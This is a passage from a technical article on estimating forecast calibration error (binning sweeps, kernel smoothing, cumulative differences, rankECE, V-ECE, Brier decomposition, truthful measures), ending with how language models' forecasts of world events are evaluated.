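If tied forecasts stay together, the sweep reaches ten bins on the 200 forecasts, which the ties reduce to seven. The event frequencies are then 0.10, 0.10, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.85, and the ECE is 0.060. With eleven bins, the forecasts of 0.25 and 0.35 are in separate bins and the event frequency drops from 0.35 in the first to 0.30 in the second, so the sweep stops. It would have continued if one more of the ten events forecast at 0.35 had occurred. The stopping point therefore depends partly on luck, and the analyst still has to decide how to handle ties.

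Roelofs and colleagues tested whether the sweep leads to better decisions. For each of ten image classifiers, they used a calibration measure to choose between three ways of correcting the classifier's confidence:

- replacing each confidence score with the share of right answers in its bin;
- isotonic regression;
- temperature scaling, which uses a single number to make all the scores more or less extreme.

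A choice counted as right if it matched the choice based on a smooth curve fitted to the classifier's results. The sweep led to the right method for 7 of the 10 classifiers, and the standard measure with 15 equal-width bins did so for 3. Both measures averaged squared gaps instead of absolute ones. Ten classifiers is a small sample, and both measures led to the wrong method for both ImageNet classifiers. The fitted curves used to define the right choice also never decreased, which probably favoured the sweep.

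In simulations of realistic classifiers by Roelofs and colleagues, the sweep's average bias was about 30% smaller than that of the debiased estimate, which subtracts the expected effect of chance. The debiased estimate was better for perfectly calibrated classifiers. Both improve on 15 equal-width bins, and the difference between them is small enough that the researchers call it partly "splitting hairs".

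### Smoothed curves

A smoothed curve estimates c(p) at each point from the forecasts nearby, and gives the nearest ones the most weight. The simplest version is kernel regression:

ĉ(p) = Σ K((p_i − p)/h) y_i / Σ K((p_i − p)/h),

where the kernel K is a function that decreases with distance, and h is the bandwidth. The curve has no bin edges, so a small change in a forecast no longer moves it abruptly from one bin to another. But someone has to choose the bandwidth, which does the same job as the width of a bin.

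Suppose that the weight falls in a straight line from 1 at distance zero to 0 at distance h. With a bandwidth of 0.2, the neighbours on each side of a forecast value in the example get half weight. The estimate at 0.55 is then (2.5 + 4 + 3.5)/(5 + 10 + 5), or 0.50, instead of the raw frequency of 0.40. The average distance from the diagonal over the 200 forecasts depends heavily on h:

| Bandwidth | Average distance |
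|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.070 |
| 0.2 | 0.045 |
| 0.4 | 0.067 |
| Unlimited | 0.272 |

A bandwidth of 0.1 gives the neighbours no weight, so the result is the ordinary ECE. As the bandwidth grows, the distance first falls because chance variation averages out, then rises because the curve becomes too flat. With an unlimited bandwidth, the estimate everywhere is the overall event frequency, 0.335, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would look severely overconfident. Very wide bins instead hide errors, which is why a single bin gives only 0.010.

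There are two common remedies for this flattening. The first is to smooth the errors y − p instead of the outcomes, in which case an unlimited bandwidth also gives 0.010. The second is to fit a sloping line at each point instead of taking an average. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's expected outcomes lie on the diagonal, which is a straight line, so local lines introduce no flattening at any bandwidth.

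Loess, the local regression behind most medical calibration curves and the ICI, uses this second remedy. At each point it takes a fixed share of the forecasts, the closest ones, weights them by closeness and fits a line or a gentle curve. The share acts as the bandwidth. An older version called lowess can also reduce the weight of outliers, but Austin and Steyerberg switched this feature off. With it on, the routine could treat the few events that follow forecasts of 5% as outliers and discount them, even though the curve has to measure how often those events occur.

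The analyst can also fit a logistic regression of the outcome on the forecast using a spline, which is a curve made of cubic pieces that join smoothly at points called knots. The analyst chooses how many knots to use and where to put them. Each piece is fairly simple, so a spline with three or four knots cannot follow a curve that crosses the diagonal many times.

Austin and Steyerberg compared loess, lowess and splines on the heart-attack data. With all three, the ICI was 0.026 or 0.027 for the random forests and 0.020 or 0.021 for the boosted trees. The choice of method did change which logistic regression had the lower ICI. The model with splines had an ICI 0.001 lower than the other model when the calibration curve was estimated with loess and 0.002 higher when it was estimated with splines, but differences this small are not worth interpreting.

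They also simulated models that had the right form, using samples of 1,000 to 5,000 patients. Lowess generally gave the lowest ICI and splines the highest, and all the values fell towards zero as the samples grew. Such models are nearly perfectly calibrated, so most of the ICI was estimation error, and lowess gave lower values mainly because it smoothed away more of the chance variation. For a badly calibrated model, the same amount of smoothing could hide real miscalibration.

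### Conflicting evidence on kernel estimates

Roelofs and colleagues used simulations to test a kernel estimate that Zhang and colleagues published in 2020. It had a much larger bias than any of the binned methods for realistic image classifiers, but the smallest bias of all for perfectly calibrated ones. Roelofs and colleagues attribute the large bias to the estimate's kernel and bandwidth rule, which had worked well on the smoother artificial data in the original study. The small bias for perfectly calibrated classifiers is of little practical use, because an analyst doesn't know beforehand whether a model is perfectly calibrated.

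In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) benchmarked a different kernel estimate. Its developers had proved that it approaches the true calibration error as the data grow, but it was too high on 99% of the simulated data sets with three or more classes. With many classes, each forecast is a list of probabilities and few other forecasts are close to it, so the kernel has little to average.

That second result is less relevant to forecasts of a single event, where all the forecasts lie on one line. But together the two studies suggest that a kernel estimate is reliable only if its bandwidth rule suits the data, and that a rule tuned on one kind of data can fail on another. Reporting the result for several bandwidths, as one would for several bin counts, is an easy safeguard.

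### Cumulative differences

Cumulative differences need neither bins nor a bandwidth:

1. Sort the forecasts from lowest to highest, with ties in random order.
2. For each one, compute the outcome minus the forecast.
3. Keep a running total of these differences, divided by the number of forecasts n.
4. Report the largest absolute value of the running total, and its range, which is the highest value minus the lowest (counting the starting value of zero).

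In symbols, the running total after k forecasts is

C_k = (1/n) Σ (y_i − p_i), summed over the k lowest forecasts.

For the 200 forecasts, the running totals after each of the ten forecast values are +3, +1, +3, +2.5, +3, +1.5, +2, +0.5, 0 and −2 events. Dividing by 200 gives a largest deviation of 0.015 and a range of 0.015 + 0.010 = 0.025.

To judge these values, Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues divide them by the standard deviation that the final total would have under perfect calibration,

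σ = (1/n) √(Σ p_i(1 − p_i)),

which is 0.025 here. The largest deviation is then 0.60 standard units and the range 0.99. In large samples with distinct forecasts, chance alone gives √(π/2), or about 1.25, for the largest deviation and 2√(2/π), or about 1.60, for the range. The example has ten tied groups, and checking the total only at the end of each group lowers these chance values, though by too little to change the conclusion. The cumulative differences give no sign of miscalibration.

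A plot of C_k against k/n also shows where the errors are. The slope between any two points is the average outcome minus the average forecast for the forecasts in between. The line rises by 0.015 over the first 60 forecasts, which are 30% of the total, so its slope is 0.05, the gap in the first bin. Over the 60 forecasts above 0.5, it falls by 0.025, a slope of −0.083, so these forecasts were about 8 percentage points too high on average. The height of the line doesn't measure the error at a given forecast, because it also includes the differences accumulated from all lower forecasts.

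*Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population* (Tygert, 2021) uses plots of this kind to compare a group with the population it belongs to. In a simulation with 5,000 group members, their outcomes differed from the population's in a narrow range of scores near 0.25. Ten bins blurred the difference, and with 50 bins it was hard to pick out among the many random ups and downs, but the cumulative plot showed it clearly. The reader still has to choose the resolution by eye, by deciding how long a stretch to measure the slope over.

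Dividing the deviation by σ measures the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the error. For all 1,281,167 ImageNet images, Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues found a largest deviation of 0.033, or 112 standard units. For the roughly 1,300 images of night snakes, the largest deviation was 0.081, but this was only 6.6 standard units because the sample was much smaller.

### What cumulative differences leave out

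Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues call binned scores largely unusable. They prove that, given enough forecasts, the cumulative measures distinguish any miscalibrated forecaster from a calibrated one, which is an advantage for testing calibration.

The cumulative measures have a serious drawback as descriptions of how large the errors are. In a later paper, Dimitriadis and colleagues object that they "lack intuition and ease of interpretation". The range is the largest net error over any unbroken stretch of sorted forecasts, as a share of all forecasts. It is neither the area between the calibration curve and the diagonal nor an average distance. In the example, this stretch runs from 0.55 to 0.95, where 5 fewer events happened than expected, out of 200 forecasts.

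Errors of opposite sign within a stretch of forecasts cancel in the running total. For the overconfident curve c(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p with evenly spread forecasts, the total rises to 0.0625 at a forecast of 0.5 and then returns to zero, so its range is half the true ECE of 0.125. With unlimited data, the range equals the ECE if the curve stays on one side of the diagonal, and is at least half the ECE if the curve crosses once.

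When the curve crosses the diagonal many times, the range of the running total can be far smaller than the ECE. For example, a curve from Chatterjee and Barber alternates between 0.2 above and 0.2 below the diagonal for 25 cycles. Each half-cycle contains 2% of the forecasts, so the running total never exceeds 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004, although the true ECE is 0.2. With 10,000 forecasts, chance alone would produce a range of about 0.0075. Enough data is still guaranteed to reveal any miscalibration, but this curve would require a very large number of forecasts.

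The cumulative range is therefore a good test to report alongside the absolute area, but not instead of it. A small range rules out a large error in one direction over a long stretch, which is often what users most need to know.

### Multiplying the errors of neighbours

The rankECE of Chatterjee and Barber estimates the squared ECE, the average of (c(p) − p)², from pairs of neighbouring forecasts. After sorting the forecasts, the analyst computes

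rankECE = (1/n) Σ (y_i − p_i)(y_{i+1} − p_{i+1}),

where the sum runs over all n − 1 pairs of neighbours.

The previous section used such products within a bin, where chance cancels out on average and only (c(p) − p)² remains. Neighbours in the sorted list have nearly the same forecast, so their products should average close to the squared ECE. If forecasts of 0.70 and 0.71 are neighbours and only the first event happens, the product is 0.30 × (−0.71) = −0.213. A single product gives very little information, but when the forecasts are calibrated, the positive and negative products cancel out on average.

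The basic formula assumes that all forecasts are different, but many of the 200 forecasts are tied. If each group of tied forecasts were sorted by outcome, most neighbours would have the same outcome and the products would be far too high, so tied forecasts should go in random order. Averaged over all random orders, rankECE is −0.0038, close to the −0.0041 of the debiased estimate with ten bins.

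Chatterjee and Barber also derive a test. For perfectly calibrated forecasts in a large sample, rankECE has approximately a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation

√(Σ p_i²(1 − p_i)²) / n.

This is 0.0104 in the example, so −0.0038 is well within the range of chance. To be significant at the 5% level, the value would have to exceed 0.017, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 0.13. The method removes the choice of bins, but 200 forecasts are still too few to reliably detect errors of a few percentage points.

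On average, rankECE is never higher than the true squared ECE. It can be lower, because neighbours with slightly different forecasts may have errors of opposite sign. The shortfall is at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total variation of c(p) − p, the sum of all its rises and falls between 0 and 1. For c(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p, the difference falls steadily from 0.25 to −0.25, so V is 0.5 and the shortfall is at most 1.5/n. For the curve with 25 cycles, the shortfall is at most 21/n, which is 0.0021 with 10,000 forecasts, compared with a true value of 0.04.

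In simulations with a smooth curve, a curve with ten narrow spikes, and one that oscillates faster and faster, rankECE needed far fewer forecasts than the binned estimates to come close to the true value. It also did best for the four language models that classify Amazon reviews.

These results make rankECE the most convenient estimate of the squared ECE when forecasts have many distinct values, though it doesn't provide a curve or the absolute area. Its square root is on the probability scale but is undefined when the estimate is negative, which happens about half the time for a calibrated forecaster.

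### V-ECE

V-ECE, the method of Berta and colleagues, does estimate the absolute ECE. It splits the data to avoid judging a curve by the outcomes that shaped it:

1. Divide the forecasts at random into five parts.
2. Fit a calibration curve to four of the parts, using any method that predicts outcomes from forecasts.
3. For each forecast in the fifth part, see whether the fitted curve is above or below the diagonal.
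4. If it is above, record y − p. If it is below, record p − y.
5. Do the same for the other four parts and average everything recorded.

The recorded value averages |c(p) − p| where the fitted curve is on the correct side of the diagonal and −|c(p) − p| where it is on the wrong side. The expected result therefore never exceeds the true ECE, and equals it if the curve is always on the correct side. Only the curve's side matters, not its height, so even a crude curve can give a good estimate. Where the forecasts are nearly calibrated, the correct side is hard to guess, but a wrong guess lowers the expected result only slightly.

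The binned ECE uses the same formula, with the side of each bin chosen after seeing its outcomes. In the example, picking whichever side makes the result larger for each of the ten values gives 14/200, or 0.070. Suppose instead that earlier data had led an analyst to expect overconfidence, with the curve above the diagonal for predictions under 0.5 and below it for predictions over 0.5. Those sides give (3 + 5)/200, or 0.040. This number still varies by chance, but it has no upward bias because the analyst chose the sides before seeing these outcomes.

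The remaining choice is how to fit the curve. Berta and colleagues recommend temperature scaling followed by corrections from a series of small decision trees. Every method gives a lower bound on average, so they look for the method with the highest result.

Their benchmark has 176 models that predict events from tables of data, with test sets of about 900 to 10,000 cases. To know the true calibration error, they used a separate AI model to fit a curve to each model's real results, treated that curve as the truth, and drew new outcomes from it. V-ECE with a simple family of curves called Beta calibration was the most accurate of the 16 methods for the absolute ECE. The recommended version was close behind. It was statistically tied with three other methods, including the ordinary binned ECE with 15 equal-mass bins, and significantly more accurate than the remaining eleven, which include 15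 equal-width bins, isotonic regression fitted to all the data, and two kernel methods.

The versions of V-ECE were too high on 13% to 34% of the data sets, while most methods that fit and evaluate the curve on the same outcomes were too high on 69% to 98%. However, V-ECE tends to be too low. Its typical result was 84% of the true absolute ECE, but only 37% of the true squared ECE, which depends on the height of the curve as well as which side of the diagonal it is on. The methods that use all the data at once were better at ranking the models of one data set by absolute ECE.

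Most of these models were well calibrated, with a median true ECE of 0.012, so the benchmark mainly covers small errors. Still, the tie with equal-mass bins shows that for a single event and a few thousand forecasts, a decent choice of bins can be about as accurate as a much more elaborate method. V-ECE has a clearer lead with three or more classes, where it was the most accurate on all three measures tested.

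### Why no estimator works for every curve

None of these methods can be reliable for every possible curve, because if forecasts can take any value around q, every estimator of the squared ECE is off by about q(1 − q)/2 on some data. This is the theorem in the first section, which Chatterjee and Barber adapt from the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*.

The argument is the earlier comparison of two worlds, with all the forecasts very close to q instead of 0.5. Where every event happens with probability q, the squared ECE is practically zero. Where each forecast value has a fixed outcome, assigned at random, the curve is at 1 for a share q of the values and at 0 for the rest, so the squared ECE is

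q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q² = q(1 − q).

Samples have the same distribution in both worlds, so an estimator has the same average in both. That average differs from at least one of the two true values by at least half the distance between them. In the second world, rankECE and V-ECE would both average about zero, making a badly miscalibrated forecaster look calibrated.

The theorem is consistent with Chatterjee and Barber's proof that rankECE approaches the true squared ECE for every fixed curve as the data grow. But some curves need more data than analysts have, and they can't tell from the data whether theirs is one of those curves.

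Limiting the curve's irregularity solves the problem. One way is to limit the steepness of c(p) − p to L, as the cube-root rule also does. The total variation V between 0 and 1 is then at most L, so rankECE falls short by at most (L + 1)/n. Limiting V directly is a weaker condition that also works. It allows sudden jumps of limited total size, such as one at 50% for a forecaster who uses that number to mean "no idea".

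The assumption behind isotonic regression, that c(p) never falls, is also sufficient. Under this assumption, c(p) rises by at most 1 in total and p rises by 1, so V is at most 2. The average shortfall of rankECE is then at most 3/n, or 0.0003 with 10,000 forecasts, even if the curve rises in steps.

An analyst doesn't need these conditions when forecast values repeat, because with enough data they can count the outcomes at each value, even if the curve jumps sharply between 50% and 51%.

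## What a small area leaves out

A forecaster who gave all 200 events in the running example a probability of 33.5%, the share that happened (the base rate), would have an absolute area and an ECE of zero. But these forecasts don't distinguish likelier events from less likely ones. The example's forecaster distinguishes them much better, since 10 of the 100 events given 5% or 15% happened, compared with 17 of the 20 given 95%. Yet this forecaster's binned ECE is 0.070, worse than the constant forecaster's.

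The Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, ranks the two forecasters in the opposite order from the area. It is 0.223 for the constant forecaster and 0.152 for the example's forecaster, and lower is better.

A rough guess at the base rate is enough to lower the ECE, since any constant forecast from 27% to 40% would have had an ECE below the forecaster's 0.070. Hartline and colleagues prove more generally that replacing every forecast with the forecaster's own average never increases the error measured by the ECE, its binned versions or the other calibration measures in use at the time, whatever the outcomes. In the example, the average is 0.345, and the replacement lowers the ECE from 0.070 to 0.010 but raises the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.223.

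The same thing happens with real models. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) compared 21 methods of predicting events from tables of data, one of which always gives the base rate. The base-rate method had the best average rank on an ECE-type measure, but on the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, it tended to beat only three of the other 20.

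### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score separates into a part for calibration and a part for telling events apart. Suppose that bin k holds n_k forecasts, all equal to p_k, with an event frequency of ȳ_k. For each outcome y in the bin,

p_k − y = (p_k − ȳ_k) + (ȳ_k − y).

Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and a cross term. The cross term adds up to zero over the bin, because the differences ȳ_k − y do. The squares (ȳ_k − y)² add up to n_k ȳ_k(1 − ȳ_k), because each outcome is 0 or 1. With N forecasts in total,

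Brier score = (1/N) Σ n_k (ȳ_k − p_k)² + (1/N) Σ n_k ȳ_k(1 − ȳ_k).

The second sum is the average variance of the outcomes within the bins. It equals their overall variance minus the variance of the bin frequencies around the base rate ȳ:

(1/N) Σ n_k ȳ_k(1 − ȳ_k) = ȳ(1 − ȳ) − (1/N) Σ n_k (ȳ_k − ȳ)².

Substituting this gives the split that Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

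For the 200 forecasts, the Brier score is the reliability term minus the resolution plus the uncertainty, or 0.0060 − 0.0768 + 0.2228 = 0.1520. The uncertainty, 0.335 × 0.665, depends only on the events. The resolution measures how far the event frequencies spread around the base rate, and more than two thirds of it comes from the forecasts of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.95. Forecasts unrelated to the outcomes would have had a resolution of about 0.010 by chance, so chance does not explain most of the 0.0768. The constant forecaster's reliability term and resolution are both zero, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty, 0.2228.

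A lower reliability term in the Brier score means better calibration, despite the name. The term squares the same ten gaps used for the absolute area and weights them by the number of forecasts in each bin. The area is 0.080 and the reliability term is 0.0060, only 4% of the Brier score. The term is at least the square of the ECE, so with an ECE of 0.05 it adds at least 0.0025 to the Brier score. The area sets no such minimum, because a wide bin with hardly any forecasts can account for most of it.

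### Miscalibration and discrimination under any score

Murphy's split is exact only if each bin contains a single forecast value. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend a more general one, which needs no bins chosen by hand and also works for other scores. It uses three averages: the score S_X of the original forecasts, the score S_C after isotonic regression has recalibrated them, and the score S_R of the constant base rate. Then

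S_X = (S_X − S_C) − (S_R − S_C) + S_R.

The first bracket is the miscalibration, or how much recalibration would improve the score. The second is the discrimination, or how much better the recalibrated forecasts are than the constant forecast. Neither bracket can be negative. The last term is the uncertainty. For the Brier score of the 200 forecasts, the split is 0.0054 − 0.0762 + 0.2228 = 0.1520. This split would match Murphy's exactly if the event frequencies never fell as the forecast value rose.

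In a later paper, Dimitriadis and colleagues split the Brier scores of four sets of day-ahead solar flare forecasts from 2016 and 2017 into components. The uncertainty component was 0.211.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 |
| Royal Observatory of Belgium | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 |
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 |
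| Trinity College Dublin | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 |

The Korean forecasts are almost as well calibrated as NOAA's, but their discrimination is less than half as high. They have a better Brier score than the Dublin forecasts only because they are better calibrated. After recalibration, the Dublin forecasts would score about 0.16 and the Korean ones about 0.18. These scores are slightly too low, because the recalibration uses the same outcomes as the scoring.

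### Shading forecasts to offset past errors

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. The Brier score is proper. If an event has probability q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest at p = q.

The absolute area is not a proper scoring rule. It depends on the whole record of forecasts, so a forecaster can use a deliberately wrong forecast to cancel an earlier error. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, give an example with events in groups of three. The first event is a fair coin toss, the second certainly won't happen and the third certainly will. An honest forecaster says 0.5, 0 and 1. A dishonest one also says 0.5 for the first event, then says 0.5 again for the impossible event if the first happened, or for the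 certain event if it didn't. Either way, exactly one of the two events forecast at 0.5 happens, so the area and the ECE are zero.

With 100 such groups, the honest forecaster's event frequency at 0.5 would be off by 0.04 on average, giving an ECE of about 0.013. The dishonest forecaster's Brier score is twice as high, at 0.167 instead of 0.083, because that forecaster gave 100 of the predictable events a forecast of 0.5. A weather forecaster could do the same by announcing a 50% chance of rain on a day that is sure to be dry, to make up for too many wet days among earlier 50% forecasts.

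The trick works even when no event is certain. Haghtalab and colleagues study a smoothed measure related to the ECE, for independent events whose probabilities all stay away from 0 and 1. An honest forecaster's total error grows with the square root of the number of forecasts, while a strategic forecaster's can grow far more slowly.

Even if all forecasts are due before any outcome is known, a forecaster can reduce the ECE by making less informative forecasts. Suppose that 200 events have probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the forecaster knows each one. Reporting those probabilities gives an average ECE of about 0.070 with ten equal-width bins. Reporting 50% for every event gives about 0.023, because chance errors are smaller in one large group than in ten small ones.

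### Measures that honest forecasts minimize

Researchers call a calibration measure truthful if its expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. A measure that is always zero is truthful but useless, so they also require the measure to approach zero for a calibrated forecaster as the data grow, and to stay above zero for a miscalibrated one.

The Brier score is truthful but fails the first of these extra requirements. A perfect forecast of a fair coin always scores 0.25. *From Uncertainty to Precision* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which even the true probabilities had Brier scores above 0.23.

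Hartline and colleagues constructed the first perfectly truthful measures that meet both requirements, for forecasts made before any outcomes are known. For an honest forecaster, the expected squared difference between the number of events in a bin and the sum of its forecasts is the sum of p(1 − p) over the bin's forecasts p. The total over all bins is therefore the same however the forecasts are grouped. The ordinary squared ECE divides each bin's squared difference by its number of forecasts, which makes a few large bins look better than many small ones. Leaving out that division removes the incentive to be vague. With equal-mass bins, every squared difference is divided by the same number, so the squared binned ECE is already truthful if the bins are exactly equal in size and tied forecasts are ordered randomly.

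In a finite sample, the expected value of these measures for a calibrated forecaster is proportional to the forecaster's expected Brier score, so calibrated forecasters who discriminate better also get lower values. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to measure calibration alone, but *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* treats it as an advantage. In its tests on image classifiers, more accurate models had lower truthful errors regardless of the number of bins, which was not true of the usual confidence error. The guarantee covers only models that are already close to calibrated.

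Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that when outcomes arrive one at a time, no perfectly truthful measure can meet both of the other requirements, even if the events are independent. The simplest case of their argument has ten fair coin tosses followed by ten events that are certain to happen. With probability 1/1,024, none of the first ten events happens. An honest forecaster then switches from 0.5 to 1, leaving a record of ten forecasts of 0.5 with no events among them. A forecaster who keeps saying 0.5 has ten events out of twenty, which looks perfectly calibrated. With enough forecasts, any measure that separates calibrated from miscalibrated records must score the second record as better, so a forecaster can gain by planning to lie in this rare case.

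However, Gokul and colleagues also construct measures under which forecasters can gain little by lying, and the possible gain shrinks nearly exponentially as the number of forecasts grows. They start from an ordinary calibration measure, subtract an allowance for chance, replace negative results with zero and add a small multiple of the Brier score. The allowance removes most of the incentive to correct chance errors, and the Brier score penalizes dishonest forecasts.

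### Opposite errors in two groups

A curve can also lie on the diagonal when errors in opposite directions for different people cancel out. Suppose a model predicts the probability of complications after surgery at two clinics, and assigns each of three probabilities to 50 patients per clinic.

| Forecast | Events at clinic A | Events at clinic B | Pooled frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 0.20 |
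| 0.5 | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 35 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 0.80 |

Every forecast is 10 percentage points too high at clinic A and 10 points too low at clinic B, but when the clinics are pooled, the gaps between curve and diagonal are all zero. More data and narrower bins would not reveal these errors, which cancel among patients with exactly the same forecast. Correcting the forecasts separately for each clinic would lower the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.18.

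The pooled result also depends on the mix of patients. If clinic B later supplies three quarters of them, the pooled event frequency rises to 5 points above every forecast, even though calibration at each clinic is unchanged. An analyst who knows which groups matter should draw a curve for each and allow for the greater noise in small groups.

### Measures that disagree about who is better

*Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* uses an example to show how miscalibration measures can rank the same forecasters differently. One of the measures, popular in insurance, has the confusing abbreviation ABC, for "area between the curves". Its curves show the shares of total predicted and actual claims that come from the customers with the lowest predictions, so ABC is not the area between the calibration curve and the diagonal.

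In the example, the true probabilities Z are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first forecaster says 0.5(1 − b) + bZ, which pulls every probability towards 0.5. The second says Z + q cos(2πZ), which is too high at both ends of the scale and too low in the middle. With b = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the results are:

| | ABC | Mean squared distance | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 0.017 | 0.0008 | 0.025 |
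| Second forecaster | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.064 |

The second forecaster's errors are larger, but they cancel because the ABC adds signed errors, weighted by the rank of the forecast. An ABC of zero therefore does not prove that a forecaster is calibrated. The paper's squared version of the ABC is zero only for calibrated forecasters.

The miscalibration term of a proper score can also rank forecasts differently depending on which score is used. In the solar flare data, the Korean forecasts have the second-lowest miscalibration of the four under the Brier score but the highest under the logarithmic score, where it is infinite because they gave a probability of zero to at least one outcome that occurred. A single such error has little effect on an average of absolute or squared gaps, but anyone who had bet everything on the forecast would have lost it all.

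### What size of error matters

When a user must decide whether to act, the cost of miscalibration depends on where it occurs. Suppose the user can pay θ to prevent a loss of 1. Paying is worthwhile if the event's probability is above θ, so a user who takes forecasts at face value pays whenever the forecast is above θ. An error changes the decision only if θ lies between the forecast p and the true frequency c. The wrong decision then costs |c − θ| on average, which is at most |c − p|. The average cost over all forecasts is therefore at most the ECE.

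The actual loss can be far lower. If we treat the observed frequencies of the 200 forecasts as the true ones, a user with a threshold of 0.20 loses nothing. The average loss per event is 0.005 at a threshold of 0.50 and 0.009 at a threshold of 0.07, compared with an ECE of 0.070.

It is hard to guarantee a limit on decision losses while also giving forecasters a reason to report honestly. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) reports that the approximately truthful measure Haghtalab and colleagues designed for forecasts made in sequence cannot provide this guarantee.

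The absolute area counts an error of 5 percentage points the same wherever it occurs, but an error near a decision threshold can matter more than a larger one elsewhere. If doctors treat patients whose risk is above 10%, a forecast of 12% for patients with a true risk of 7% leads to unnecessary treatment, while a forecast of 50% for patients with a true risk of 45% doesn't change their treatment.

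Errors near 0 and 1 can be serious even without a threshold. An insurer that expects 1% of 1,000 houses to flood plans for 10 claims. If the true probability is 6%, there will be about 60. If the insurer expects 50% and the true probability is 55%, there will be about 550 claims instead of 500. Both errors add 0.0025 to the expected Brier score. But the first adds 0.059 to the expected logarithmic score, almost twelve times as much as the second, which adds 0.005. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who found it unacceptable to take small differences between small probabilities so seriously, but for an insurer the larger penalty seems about right.

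A user with a known threshold θ can evaluate forecasts at that threshold directly. Dimitriadis and colleagues do this with a score that penalizes a false alarm by 2θ and a missed event by 2(1 − θ). Averaging this score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives the Brier score. For flares, the Dublin forecasts were better than the Korean ones at thresholds up to about 0.30 and worse above 0.50, a difference that neither the Brier score nor the area shows.

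### Why the area is still worth reporting

The absolute area is in units of probability, so it is easy to interpret, whereas a Brier score of 0.152 means little without the base rate. The area can also reveal faults that other common measures miss. In one simulation, Fernandes Machado and colleagues cubed the true probabilities, which turns 0.5 into 0.125. They report that traditional performance measures did not get worse. Measures of how well forecasts rank events could not have changed, because cubing preserves their order.

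Miscalibration is also often easier to repair than poor discrimination. A user can replace each forecast with the frequency that followed it in the past, if the pattern persists, but this cannot make the constant forecaster informative. The European system's original rain forecasts for Niamey had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 of a constant base-rate forecast, because their miscalibration of 0.066 outweighed their discrimination of 0.044. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that the statistically corrected version had a miscalibration of 0.018 and a Brier score of 0.232, although its discrimination was also lower, at 0.030.

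Recalibration doesn't always improve a model's predictions. In Manokhin and Grønhaug's comparison, Beta calibration improved the logarithmic score in 67% of cases, while Platt scaling, which fits a simple S-shaped curve, did so in only half. For CatBoost, one of the strongest models, recalibration generally made the score worse. This may be partly because fitting the correction used data that would otherwise have trained the model.

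## Measuring the calibration of AI forecasts of world events

Researchers test how well language models forecast by prompting them for the probability that a party will win an election, for example, or that a company will release a product by a certain date. They usually take the questions from Metaculus, a website where people submit forecasts, or from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. Traders on these markets buy contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens, so the price serves as the crowd's probability. Once a question resolves, the model's probability and the outcome form a pair like the 200 in the running example.

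*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) recounts that models of GPT-3's generation did worse than a constant forecast of 50% because they tended to give very high or very low probabilities. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled humans on its benchmark, ForecastBench, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935).

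These comparisons use accuracy scores, which don't measure calibration separately. The calibration studies below tested older models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so their results may not hold for current systems.

### Why forecasting questions strain the method

Resolved questions are scarce. Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament had 297 scored questions. With ten equal-width bins and evenly spread forecasts, even a perfectly calibrated bot would have an average ECE of about 0.057 on that many questions, and a higher one on the smaller set of questions about any single topic.

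Language models' round-number answers often fall exactly on a bin edge. People round too. Lu cites research in which typical forecasters favoured multiples of 10%, while "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, were the most likely to use single percentage points.

Most questions in a test set may resolve "no", as 83% did in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026). A forecaster who gave every question there a 17% chance of "yes" would have had an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.141, slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4's 0.146. Good forecasters also make few high forecasts on such a skewed set, which makes the absolute area especially noisy.

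Several questions often depend on one event. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026), the model is given a list of an event's possible outcomes and assigns a probability to each. If exactly one of ten candidates can win, nine of the ten questions must resolve "no". A model with no information that gives every candidate 10% will match the observed frequency exactly in every election, so its gap is always zero. Other links between questions increase the noise instead. If a stock index closes above 6,050, it also closes above 6,000, and a model that was wrong about one of these questions was probably wrong about both. Resampling whole events, as described earlier, preserves both kinds of link. Dai and colleagues avoid much of the problem in a second test set by picking one question at random from each Kalshi event.

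The probability for one question can also change many times before the question resolves. On the last day, the outcome is often almost known, so a market price from that day is weak evidence of how well calibrated forecasts were a month earlier. A fair comparison between the crowd and a model requires forecasts made at the same time with similar information. Lu asks each model every question five times but combines the answers into one forecast, so the repetitions don't inflate the sample size.

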